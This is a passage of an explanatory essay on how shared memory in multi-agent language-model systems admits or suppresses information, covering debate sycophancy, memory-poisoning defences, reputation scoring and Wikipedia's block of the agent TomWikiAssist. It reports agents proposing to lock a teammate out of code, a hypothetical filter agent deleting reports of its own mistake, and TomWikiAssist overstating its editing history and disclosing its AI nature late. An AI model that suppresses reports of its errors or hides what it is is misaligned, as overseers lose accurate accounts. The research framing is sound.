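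Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy, which they define as excessive agreement with other agents. Debaters that abandoned right answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. The two measures overlap, which weakens this evidence. A model assigned the sycophancy scores by checking for agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning of their own.

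### Why agents can't screen their own changes of mind

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that it is hard to build a safeguard that lets an agent keep the revisions that correct its mistakes and blocks the ones that introduce new mistakes. A revision does harm if the agent's first answer was right and may do good if it was wrong, so the agent can identify harmful revisions only if it knows whether its first answer was right. An agent that knew this reliably would have little need for the other agents' opinions.

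Hu tested whether signals such as a model's stated confidence and its internal activity can show when its answers are correct. Hu scored each signal by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model family and the questions. A filter based on such signals caught about 95% of the harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. Hu also altered the models' internal activity to raise or lower their confidence in their own answers. In the practical range, this changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

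When agents without such a filter revise their answers in a group, the result depends heavily on their initial answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus in 71 to 100% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group size from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Hu estimates from the behaviour of single agents that a group moves towards the right answer if at least 36 to 39% of its members start with it. So a group can recover from a narrow wrong majority but usually not from a large one.

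The groups were small, mostly of one model, and answered multiple-choice questions. In the single-agent tests, the agent saw only how many peers disagreed and sometimes how confident they were. Reviewers who give reasons might do better, because their reasons can include information the agent lacked.

### Evidence that only one member has

Groups often discuss what everyone already knows, even though discussion should be most useful when members know different things. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with what researchers now call a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) defines it as a problem in which the information everyone shares favours a worse option, while the information members hold separately would reveal the better one if combined.

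Suppose three agents are choosing between the library and the town hall. All three know the same two advantages of the library, and each also knows one advantage of the town hall that the others don't. Each agent therefore favors the library, two points to one, although together they know three points for the town hall and only two for the library.

The group can miss this even if no agent is biased or wants to agree with the others. If each agent mentions any fact it knows with probability 0.3, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. All three advantages of the town hall come up less than 3% of the time. In a group of ten, a fact that everybody knows would come up 97% of the time, but a fact that only one agent knows would still come up 30% of the time.

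Language models have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that groups of agents consistently failed on an initial set of hidden-profile problems. It then introduced HiddenBench, which has 65 such tasks, five of them from experiments with people. *Consilience* adds that more agents or more rounds of discussion don't guarantee better reasoning. A shared store probably makes hidden profiles more common, because every agent knows what is in it. The email saying that the hall is closed may have reached only one agent's private inbox. Asking each reviewer, before any discussion, to list the relevant information it has seen that isn't in the store would help.

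### Judging before discussing

Concealed voting raised the precision of Johnson's simulated panels by about eight points, and a prompt can have a similar effect in a conversation. Xu and colleagues told agents to settle on an answer from their own knowledge, compare the group's claims with it, and justify any change. The share of right answers that GPT-4o gave up then fell from 46% to 18% when its peers had no roles, and from 56% to 17% when they did. A second prompt, which told agents to analyse how the others were trying to persuade them, lowered both shares to about 26%.

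Yu and colleagues had much less success with a reminder to think independently and judge the evidence, which lowered acceptance of the invented claims from 84.4% to 79.7%. Their reminder was less elaborate, but the difference in questions may matter more. GPT-4o could already answer its questions correctly, whereas the only information about an invented product was in the traces. Judging first therefore seems to protect only knowledge that a reviewer already has, so a reviewer of the library note would have to read the email before forming its first judgement.

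Reviewers trained to resist their peers can make new mistakes when those peers are right. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples of resisting false majorities, and the share of its right answers that it dropped when peers with roles disagreed fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when peers argued for the right answer, the trained model changed 38.5% of its own right answers to wrong ones, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever other agents told it. Adding examples of useful advice to the training cut the 38.5% to 1.1%, while the 18.2% rose only to 21.5%. Tests of reviewers trained to resist pressure should therefore include correct objections.

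### Mixed models and appointed critics

Mixing models has had modest and uneven effects on debate. In Yao and colleagues' test of academic knowledge, three Qwen agents were right 72.1% of the time, while two Qwen agents and one Llama agent were right 73.0% of the time. On common-sense questions, a Qwen agent debating a Llama agent scored 81.0%, compared with 85.5% for Qwen alone. Hu's mixed groups also did worse than their best member in all three runs, scoring 60 to 66% against the best member's 71 to 77%. Mixing requires the designer to pay for several models.

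Visible disagreement seems to help more than variety in itself. In Hu's experiments, agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers' answers were mixed. The program that runs a panel should therefore pass on dissenting answers rather than summarize the answers as "the group thinks". In Solomon Asch's experiment with humans, one dissenting ally was enough to help people resist an otherwise unanimous wrong majority. When a minority of Hu's agents had the right answer, the others still outvoted them in 71 to 100% of cases, though this range comes from only a handful of questions in each run.

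A group can also appoint a critic. Yao and colleagues came close to testing this by giving debaters instructions that ranged from "peacemaker" to "troublemaker". Teams of only highly agreeable debaters usually did worst, and the best teams often combined peacemakers and troublemakers. The gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points, but the gain over ordinary instructions was usually small. When a Qwen agent and a Llama agent debated common-sense questions, making both troublemakers raised accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1%, which was still below Qwen alone.

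Adding one more model as a judge that read the debate and chose an answer helped pairs of agents more. On academic questions, it raised the mixed pair's score from 65.8% to 72.3%. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference. With three debaters, which can already outvote one another, the judge added only about a point or two.

### Evidence from outside the discussion

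Hu's argument applies to signals that the agents already have, so a tool, a source or a person that can check the answer independently could still help. Yu and colleagues' corrections give some idea of how much. After the promoter had gone quiet, they added articles to the simulated web that refuted the claim, and acceptance fell from 84.4% to 57.1%. Sending the correction directly to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8%. Labelling the genuine background pages as official had almost no effect, presumably because those pages didn't mention the invented claim.

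These corrections required somebody to know the claim was false, and even then more than a quarter of the agents' judgements remained wrong. A designer who can't supply the truth can at least avoid hiding contradictions. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared shared memories that returned one winning fact with memories that showed debaters the conflicting facts in ranked order. Showing the conflict cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 of 122 poisoned items and, at no extra cost, raised F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by 0.34. Of the five memory mechanisms tested, this was the only one whose benefit passed a threshold set in advance.

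### Masking doubtful answers

Another approach is to remove bad arguments before they can influence anyone. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three agents first answer a question separately. The method, MAD-M², then hides answers that look wrong, and the agents answer again using the rest. In one version, a model marks each answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The other version keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose words the model gave the highest average probability, as a rough measure of confidence.

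Tian and colleagues justify this with a simple model in which an agent that reads *N* wrong answers is right with probability e^(−*αN*), where *α* measures how easily errors mislead it. If *α* is 0.3, one wrong answer lowers the probability to 74% and three lower it to 41%. The formula assumes that an agent that reads no wrong answers is always right, so it's best treated as a reason to remove errors rather than as a forecast.

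The measured gains from masking were mixed. On a set of mathematics problems, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 71.2% with ordinary debate and 80.2% when answers were masked based on perplexity. But a majority vote over six independent answers, with no debate, scored 82.0% and used fewer tokens. The order was the same for a DeepSeek mathematics model, which scored 38.6% with debate, 39.8% with masking and 44.4% with the vote. With a general Qwen model, debate beat the vote on some tests, and masking sometimes raised debate's score by about a point.

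Asking a model to mark the answers in most cases increased the tokens used in debate by 13 to 41%, while the perplexity version reduced them by about 30% because agents had less to read. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) retested both methods and found that neither was consistently better.

Masking also has the limit Hu describes, since a model that can't solve a problem can't easily tell which answers to hide. The general Qwen model removed every wrong answer in 71 to 80% of easy arithmetic problems, depending on the version, but in at most 7% of competition problems. The perplexity version will also hide the group's one right answer if that answer is the least fluent. In a shared store, masking a trace for one discussion would therefore be safer than deleting it.

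### A check that doesn't count votes

Reviewers' confidence, or their lack of it, can mislead a group. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes how hesitant reviewers accept a false claim that is stated confidently, how confident reviewers block a correct but tentative claim, and how a group in which everyone hesitates stores nothing useful. The paper's system, EquiMem, therefore ignores votes and stated confidence, and calculates a score from how a proposed entry would change the memory.

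When a memory is searched by similarity of meaning, the score has two parts. The first part falls if the new entry is close in meaning to unusually many existing entries, because such an entry would turn up in many searches. For the second part, the program randomly picks one of each reviewer's recent searches and runs it with and without the new entry. The more the results change, the lower this part is. The final score is the square root of the product of the two parts, so a high score on one part can't make up for failing the other.

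An entry gets in if its score is at least the running median score of recently admitted entries. Taken literally, this rule means the threshold can never fall, since every score added to the median has already met it. Admitted entries keep their scores, and low-scoring ones influence later searches less.

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with four kinds of memory, three debate systems and four tasks, and it came first in every combination. In one test on questions that require several facts, agents with unprotected memory answered 33.6% correctly. A language-model reviewer raised this to 39.2%, the best rival filter to 43.7% and EquiMem to 52.0%. When three of the six agents were hostile, EquiMem's performance fell by 9 to 16%. EquiMem used no extra tokens and added less than 5% to the running time, while the language-model reviewer nearly doubled token use.

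The main results measure task success, so they don't show how many false entries EquiMem admitted or how many true ones it kept out. Its method could also favour established errors. A correction such as "The library has not agreed to host us" should change what agents find when they search for the venue, but that change might give it a bad score. A store using EquiMem would need another route for corrections, such as a review of the original source.

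### Reputation earned by agreeing

EquiMem lowers a reviewer's weight for submitting invalid searches, not for disagreeing. Johnson's reputation score rewards agreement with the group, which can entrench an error that most members share.

Suppose five reviewers have each agreed with eight of ten past decisions, so each has a score of 9/12, or 0.75. Three of them start accepting a certain kind of falsehood, and the other two reject it. After ten such traces, with no later corrections, each member of the majority has a score of 19/22, or 0.86, and each dissenter has 9/22, or 0.41. If the dissenters then persuade one member of the majority, they have three votes out of five, which would have won at the start. But their combined weight is now 1.68, against 1.73 for the other two, so they lose.

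The score also gives reviewers a reason to vote against their own evidence. If four reviewers each accept a false but convincing trace with probability 0.6, a fifth who knows it is false will match the majority 82% of the time by accepting it and only 52% by rejecting it. Hiding the votes doesn't remove this incentive, because the reviewer only has to guess how the others will vote. An agent that learns from its score could therefore learn to conform without seeing another agent's vote.

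The remedy is to base reviewers' reputations on something the group didn't decide. The store can wait to update scores until a source, a test or an outcome has settled whether a trace was true. It can also slip in traces the designer already knows to be true or false, as the journal editors did when they planted errors in manuscripts. Both methods leave fewer results for scoring reviewers, so reputations change more slowly. But if a dissenter was right about the library, their reviews would count for more once the librarian confirmed it by phone.

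## How a filter suppresses true or unwelcome information

A reviewer who was right about the library can regain its reputation once the librarian confirms the facts, but the true trace that the group rejected isn't restored automatically. The group may never learn that it was true, because agents can't act on a trace they can't read. A false rejection therefore often has no visible consequence, whereas a false admission eventually results in chairs being sent to the wrong address.

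A filter can lose true traces in three ways, which call for different remedies.

| Kind of suppression | Invented example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest false rejection | A reviewer misreads a genuine confirmation from the library and rejects the note | A second reading by somebody else |
| Majority rejection of a correct minority | One agent has seen a fault, and agents that haven't seen it outvote it | Asking who has evidence before counting votes |
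| Deliberate suppression | The agent that runs the filter deletes a report of its own mistake | A record that this agent can't alter, and a different decision-maker |

Filters ordinarily reject some true claims by mistake, and some of the admission rules that Li and colleagues tested rejected most of the true ones. Deliberate suppression can target information whether or not it is true. Turkey's authorities blocked all of Wikipedia from April 2017 to January 2020 after it described the country as a sponsor of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. In the mind-virus experiment, an agent similarly proposed locking an unconverted teammate out of the code.

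A single rejection rarely shows whether the reviewer made an honest mistake or censored the report, since either kind of reviewer can write "unsourced". A pattern of rejections is more informative. If a filter rejects true reports of its operator's mistakes far more often than equally well-sourced reports about other things, honest error is a poor explanation for the difference.

### One witness against nine

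Ten agents sell tickets for the event through a payment page that double-charges one buyer in fifty. Each agent has made five test purchases. One agent saw a double charge and reported it. The other nine saw nothing wrong, and they vote to remove the report.

Those nine votes contain very little evidence. Even with the fault present, 45 purchases will all go smoothly with probability 0.98⁴⁵, or 40%, so the nine agents' experience multiplies the odds of a fault by only 0.4. The report counts for much more. An agent that makes five purchases has about a 10% chance of reporting a double charge if the page has the fault. If it has a 0.5% chance of reporting one by mistake when the page works, the report multiplies the odds by 20. Suppose one payment page in ten has such a fault, which makes the starting odds 1 to 9. After all the evidence, they are

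1/9 × 20 × 0.4 = 0.9 to 1.

The report therefore has a 47% chance of being right, although it lost by nine votes to one. That is far above the 10% threshold for a warning that wastes ten minutes if false and saves ninety if true. If the witness attached a payment record showing both charges, and this cut the chance of a mistaken report to 0.01%, the probability would rise to 98%, but the vote could still go nine to one against the report.

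The nine agents hadn't seen the fault and voted as if it didn't exist. A ballot that let them answer "I have no evidence" would have helped. A request to test the page again would also have helped, but another 45 purchases would still have a 40% chance of missing the fault. The group would need 149 purchases to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Removing the report also stops evidence from adding up. If an eleventh agent later reports a double charge while the first report is still in the store, the odds rise to about 18 to 1, or 95%. If the group has deleted the first report, it will judge the second without any supporting report, as it did the first.

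### Wikipedia's newcomers

Rejection can also discourage writers, and the store then loses what they would have contributed later. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined this on the English Wikipedia, where the number of active editors peaked in March 2007 and then fell.

To check whether a decline in newcomers' quality was the explanation, the researchers and volunteers judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share editing in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. The large changes in how Wikipedia treated these good-faith newcomers came after that drop.

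| Good-faith newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reversed in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The increase in the first row can explain only part of the fall in the second. An extra 12.1% of newcomers had an edit reversed. Even if all of them left for good, and would otherwise have stayed at the average rate, retention would have fallen by only about 3 points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles, later rejections, unfriendly messages and harder rules may account for some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues claim only that Wikipedia's reactions to its growth caused the decline at least in part, and they found a separate downward trend over the years in their statistical model that rejection didn't explain.

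In the same model, a reversal lowered the odds that a good-faith newcomer would stay by about 40%. A reversal made with a semi-automatic tool lowered them considerably more, though that estimate is imprecise. Good-faith newcomers who made clumsy edits may have been more likely both to have their edits reversed and to leave, and sorting newcomers only into good and bad faith can't control for that.

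Editors also changed how they handled rejections. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose edit is reversed raises the matter on the article's discussion page, and the editor who reversed it answers. In 2010, editors who reversed newcomers' edits by hand answered 56% of the time, while those who used Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, answered 7% of the time. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a fully automatic program, which couldn't reply. The tools also gave editors a choice between accepting and rejecting an edit, whereas an editor working by hand might have repaired a flawed one. Most of the rejected good-faith edits the researchers looked at seemed to come from misunderstanding the community's norms, which a repair or a reply could have fixed.

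A shared store can also lose the agents that contribute to it. An operator may disconnect an agent whose traces keep getting rejected, and an agent with a memory may note the rejections and stop filing reports. If this happened to the agent that saw the payment page, its report on the page would never reach a vote.

### Papers that leading journals turned down

Some of the best contributions may look wrong or unimportant to a reviewer because they are new. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 submissions, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers were cited more on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most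 cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

Journals that accept so few papers can easily miss the best ones by chance. A random draw of 62 of the 819 published papers would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result suggests that a process that was better than chance on average may have been no better than chance at the very top, but it doesn't show that the journals were biased against exceptional work.

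Other journals' records are more favourable to editors and reviewers. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, previously rejected papers did worse than the median paper at 93% of the journals that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that articles in one social simulation journal averaged 34.4 citations, compared with 13.7 for papers it had rejected that other journals then published. However, citations are a poor measure of truth. Publication in a famous journal attracts them, and a rejected paper may have improved before it appeared elsewhere.

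These figures also don't show that the editors objected to novelty. A general medical journal may turn down an excellent paper because it belongs in a specialist one. Still, the process leaves room for bias. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes the typical rejection without review as a quick decision by one editor, based on criteria such as novelty and likely interest that have no objective definition. Editors who independently screened the same submissions agreed only modestly. A shared store could have a similar bias if its filter, like EquiMem, marks a trace down for changing what agents find.

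Other journals published 80% of the rejected medical papers. Agents usually have no alternative to a shared store, so a wrong rejection there is more likely to be final.

### When sharing everything ends a line of inquiry

A group can lose a good idea without rejecting anybody's report. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If an unlucky run of early results convinces everyone that the new method is worse, nobody tries it again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

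Zollman found that scientists who heard from only a few colleagues were more likely to settle on the better method than those who heard from everyone, though they took longer. With fewer colleagues seeing each result, an unlucky run turned only some scientists away from the better method, and the others kept testing it.

In a simplified example, an old fix for a recurring software fault works 50% of the time and a new one works 60%. Two teams try the new fix, and drop it if it works in fewer than half the trials they know about. If the teams share results, they judge the new fix on the same trials and so keep or drop it together, but if they don't, the group loses it only if each team drops it separately.

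| Trials per team | Group loses the better fix, results shared | Group loses the better fix, results not shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

If each team runs five trials, there is a 43% chance that exactly one team drops the better fix. If the teams don't share their results, that team will keep using the worse fix until someone tells it the other is better.

Zollman illustrated this in a later paper with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. Perhaps more researchers would have kept looking for bacteria if fewer had read the 1954 study.

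Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the effect holds only under a small range of the model's possible conditions. It appears when the problem is hard, meaning the methods are nearly equal, each round brings few results and the community is small. When the problem is easier, scientists who share everything are about as reliable as those who share less, and much faster. The bottom row of the table is consistent with this, since more data reduces the gap from 7 points to about 1.

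This reply seems right as general policy, and making a shared store harder to read in the hope of better results would be a mistake. But six agents choosing between two similar fixes after a handful of trials do meet Zollman's conditions. They could share every result and assign one agent to keep testing the option the others have dropped, which would have fewer drawbacks than secrecy. This precaution is unnecessary for a question like the library booking, which one message can settle.

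### Rejection by origin

A filter can also reject contributions because of who wrote them, without judging their content. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, calls this the first block of an account operated by a self-proclaimed AI agent.

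The fullest report is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent's account started editing in the first week of March, mainly on AI safety and forecasting, and created several articles, though the agent later claimed to have been editing "for weeks". Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked it.

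The editors' formal reason for the block was that nobody had obtained the approval Wikipedia has long required for bots. Under a guideline in force since 24 November 2025, editors were also not supposed to use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The wider ban on text from language models wasn't the reason, because it dates from 20 March, after the block (Gizmodo, *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*, 2026).

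In a blog post of 12 March, *The Interrogation*, the agent TomWikiAssist (2026) called its block "fair" but objected that editors had asked who ran it and had "barely mentioned" its edits. Five days earlier, in *Being Flagged*, TomWikiAssist (2026) had written that the editor who first warned it hadn't checked its citations, which it claimed to have verified against databases of papers. It admitted to some wrong years and formatting errors, and to disclosing too late that it was an AI. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction". It's unclear how far the complaint was the agent's own idea, since Gizmodo reports that Jacobs "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

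The editors have a good case, mostly because of the labour of checking. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". If an article takes half an hour to check and one in ten is good, volunteers spend five hours checking for each good article. Jacobs hadn't reviewed the edits before they appeared, so the volunteers would have been the first people to look at them. A bot's operator can also apply for approval. ClueBot NG was judged on quality, in a trial where people checked a sample of its decisions.

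Some of the agent's work may have been worth keeping. The Wikipedian judged one of its articles, on the forecasting site Long Bets, to be a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. If nine in ten articles had been good, checking would have taken only 33 minutes per good article. A rule that rejects articles because of their origin loses any good ones without finding out how common they are.

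Such a rule also gives agents and their operators a reason to hide. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which routed its traffic through home internet connections and ignored warnings. Judging origin from style can also mistake human writers for agents. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that the new guideline warns that some people write like language models and tells editors to judge whether the text complies with the content policies.

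The editors who blocked TomWikiAssist were publicly enforcing an existing rule, and they accepted that they might lose some good text. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they blocked it because they disliked what its articles claimed. The later steps against the agent are harder to defend as filtering. An editor twice posted a string meant to trigger Claude's safety features and silence the agent. After the agent responded with a formal complaint about the editors' conduct, it lost access to its own discussion page, the last place on Wikipedia where it could object. By then, though, its posts had taken up a lot of volunteers' time.

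In a store that only agents write to, every trace comes from a machine, so the equivalent rule would single out a model or an operator. Origin is a reasonable guide to how closely to check a trace. It justifies outright rejection only when a checked sample has shown that good traces from that origin are too rare to be worth looking for.

### Credit for agreement between opponents

Community Notes, X's programme of user-rated notes, shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This rule is meant to prevent a majority from deciding alone which notes appear.

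The basic version of the published scoring method gives a rating of "helpful" the value 1, "somewhat helpful" 0.5 and "not helpful" 0. It then models each rating as

*rating* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of opinion. Nobody labels the raters; the program infers all the positions from who rated which notes alike. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty is five times as heavy on *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ as on the positions, so the program attributes support for a note to partisanship when it can. In the basic version, a note needs an *i*ₙ of about 0.40 to appear.

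In an invented example, eight raters have position +1, two have position −1, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for all ten. Without the penalty, *i*ₙ is 0.3 less than the average of the two sides' approval rates.

| Note | Approval among the eight | Approval among the two | Total approval | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.20 | No |
| B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.58 | Yes |

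A majority vote would treat the notes alike. The scoring method gives the two raters as much say as the eight, so the eight can't publish Note A without the two. Even if Note A is true, it stays hidden when the two simply dislike it.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Many of those were presumably poor or had too few ratings, so that figure isn't the rate of false rejection. But the programme leaves most unpublished notes in a category for notes that need more ratings, and readers of the post can't tell these from rejected notes. This is also a reason not to treat the programme's verdict as the truth when reading Johnson's replay.

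The method wouldn't have saved the report of the double charge, because it protects a minority with a recognisable position across many ratings, and the witness was one agent that happened to make the relevant purchase. Ten agents running on the same model may have no lasting divisions of opinion for the program to find. Cross-party agreement is most useful in a store whose writers represent people or organisations with opposing interests.

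### Safeguards and what they cost

When reviewers have to state a reason for a rejection, the writer can respond to it. An agent can fix "no source for the date" by adding one, but it can't work out what to fix from "unsuitable". If each reason takes two minutes to write, explaining the 380 rejections in the invented store of 1,000 traces would take nearly 13 hours. Choosing reasons from a fixed list is faster. Precise reasons also help attackers work out what to change, so a store may need to keep some details of its security checks private.

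Appeals to new reviewers can recover good traces but also let in bad ones. In the same store, suppose the writer of every rejected trace appeals to one new reviewer, who is also right 70% of the time.

| Appeal goes to | Good traces admitted (of 800) | Bad traces admitted (of 200) | Precision | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 560 | 60 | 90.3% | 1,000 |
| An independent reviewer | 728 | 102 | 87.7% | 1,380 |
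| A reviewer who shares 40% of the first one's judgements | 661 | 85 | 88.6% | 1,380 |

Recall rises from 70% to 91% if the new reviewer is independent, and to 83% if it shares two fifths of the first one's judgements. Requiring new evidence with each appeal would probably keep out some of the bad traces, but it would not help a writer whose evidence was sufficient the first time. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience*, a record of one researcher's 47 rejected manuscripts, describes one rejection that a journal reversed after an appeal. Somebody accidentally resubmitted another manuscript to the journal that had rejected it, and this time the journal sent it to reviewers and eventually published it.

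Outsiders can look for patterns of suppression if the store keeps a readable log of rejections. A Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told Gizmodo that anyone can see every edit and discussion on Wikipedia. In a store shared by agents, an agent that searches the log may pick up the rejected falsehoods, so ordinary searches should leave it out.

An "unconfirmed" label suits claims that nobody has settled yet. It keeps a doubtful trace readable, so a second witness to the double charge would find the first one's report. But some agents will believe the trace despite the label. As with Shen and colleagues' revoked policies, the label has no effect if agents never see it, so it has to be part of the text they receive.

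Dissent also needs some protection from the majority. A store's rules could let an objection backed by evidence stand until someone answers it, or keep one agent in ten working on a rejected alternative, which takes a tenth of the group's effort. The same protection helps a stubborn or malicious agent delay the group's work, so the rules might limit each operator to one open objection at a time.

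Finally, whoever writes the filter's rules shouldn't be the only one to apply them. Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's rules became harder to change after 2006, especially for newer editors, whom the rules were driving away. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues that the rule "Ignore all rules", which he proposed as a joke in 2001, now shields insiders from accountability. An AI system can also hold both roles. Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok was increasingly both suggesting and approving changes to Grokipedia, Elon Musk's alternative to Wikipedia.

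Separating the roles makes decisions slower, and people who never apply a rule may not notice that it works badly. Assigning the roles to two copies of one model separates them only weakly, since both copies are likely to misjudge the same traces. None of these measures is enough to prevent deliberate suppression if the controller can edit the log or choose who hears the appeals. A party outside the controller's influence has to hold a copy of the log, and that party must be trusted with everything the store has rejected.

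## Measuring whether a filter works

An outside party that holds a copy of the log can also help measure how well the filter works. The errors in the invented store were easy to count because the example specified in advance that 200 of its 1,000 traces were false, but nobody has a list of the false traces in a real store.

A designer can work around this by planting traces already known to be true or false, asking outsiders to review a random sample of rejected traces, and tracking withdrawn traces to see whether agents still act on them. These tests and the record of appeals together provide six measurements.

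| Figure | How to get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| False admission | Share of planted falsehoods that get in | How much bad information passes |
| False rejection | Share of planted truths that the filter rejects, and share of rejected traces that outsiders find true | How much good information the group loses |
| Time to removal | Hours from publication to removal, including falsehoods that nobody removes | How long readers are exposed |
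| Use after withdrawal | Share of agents that still act on a withdrawn trace when it matters | Whether removal reaches copies and memories |
| Agreement on planted errors | Share of planted falsehoods that every reviewer misses | Whether reviewers share blind spots |
| Appeals upheld | Share of appeals that the writer wins | Whether appeals find mistakes |

### Planting traces of known truth

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in questions with known answers, called gold questions, to check the workers' accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets two requirements for these questions. Their answers must be certain, because an ambiguous question doesn't separate careful workers from those who guess. They must also look like the ordinary questions and cover the same range. Falsehoods planted in a shared store to test a filter should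 therefore resemble the errors that agents make, such as misread emails and invented sources.

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted falsehood, so the tester has to plant truths too. For this reason, *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which paid people to check statements generated by a program, used some test questions whose right answer was "yes" and some whose right answer was "no". Some of the planted truths should be surprising, such as the report that the payment page charges some buyers twice. Otherwise a filter that rejects anything unusual could get a perfect score.

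The reviewers mustn't be able to recognise the test. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify gold questions together and then answer those more carefully. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool of gold questions makes this easier because the questions repeat. If agents share a memory, one note would be enough to warn them all, so it's safest to use each planted trace once and keep the list of traces outside the store.

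Some of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites test their volunteer reviewers by mixing posts already known to be good or bad into the review queue, with votes and authors hidden, according to Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* Reviewers who fail repeatedly can lose the right to review for a few days. The system mostly picks clear cases, such as deleted spam and posts with many upvotes, so a pass shows that a reviewer was paying attention but is weak evidence of how well they judge harder cases.

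It also picks the posts automatically and sometimes gets the answer wrong. According to a forum post on Meta Server Fault, reviewers in one queue failed more than half of the tests, but over 90% passed when the person who wrote it graded the same tests by hand. Most of the recorded failures came from errors in the answer key.

### Keeping planted traces harmless

In a test of admission review, only the reviewers need to read the planted falsehood. The program that runs the vote can record their decision and then keep the trace out, even if they voted to admit it.

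The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test with advertisements. In May 2024 it submitted 16 ads containing election disinformation to each of three platforms, scheduled them for a distant date, and withdrew them before they could run. TikTok approved all 16, YouTube approved two and X approved none.

Withdrawing a trace this early leaves the later checks untested. After a similar test in the United States, TikTok objected to Fortune (2024) that the four ads it had wrongly approved had passed only the first stage of review and never ran. In the earlier European test, Global Witness had let one ad go live to test the later checks. The ad read "It's an election year!", which is harmless but breaks TikTok's ban on political advertising. TikTok showed it more than 12,000 times in under an hour.

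To test moderators, a designer also has to publish a false note, such as one giving the capacity of a nonexistent room in a building that no agent has reason to book. The controlling program should block irreversible actions that rely on the note, and withdraw it and its recorded copies on a fixed date. Moderators may check such a note less carefully than one that would misdirect a van, so the test could underestimate their performance.

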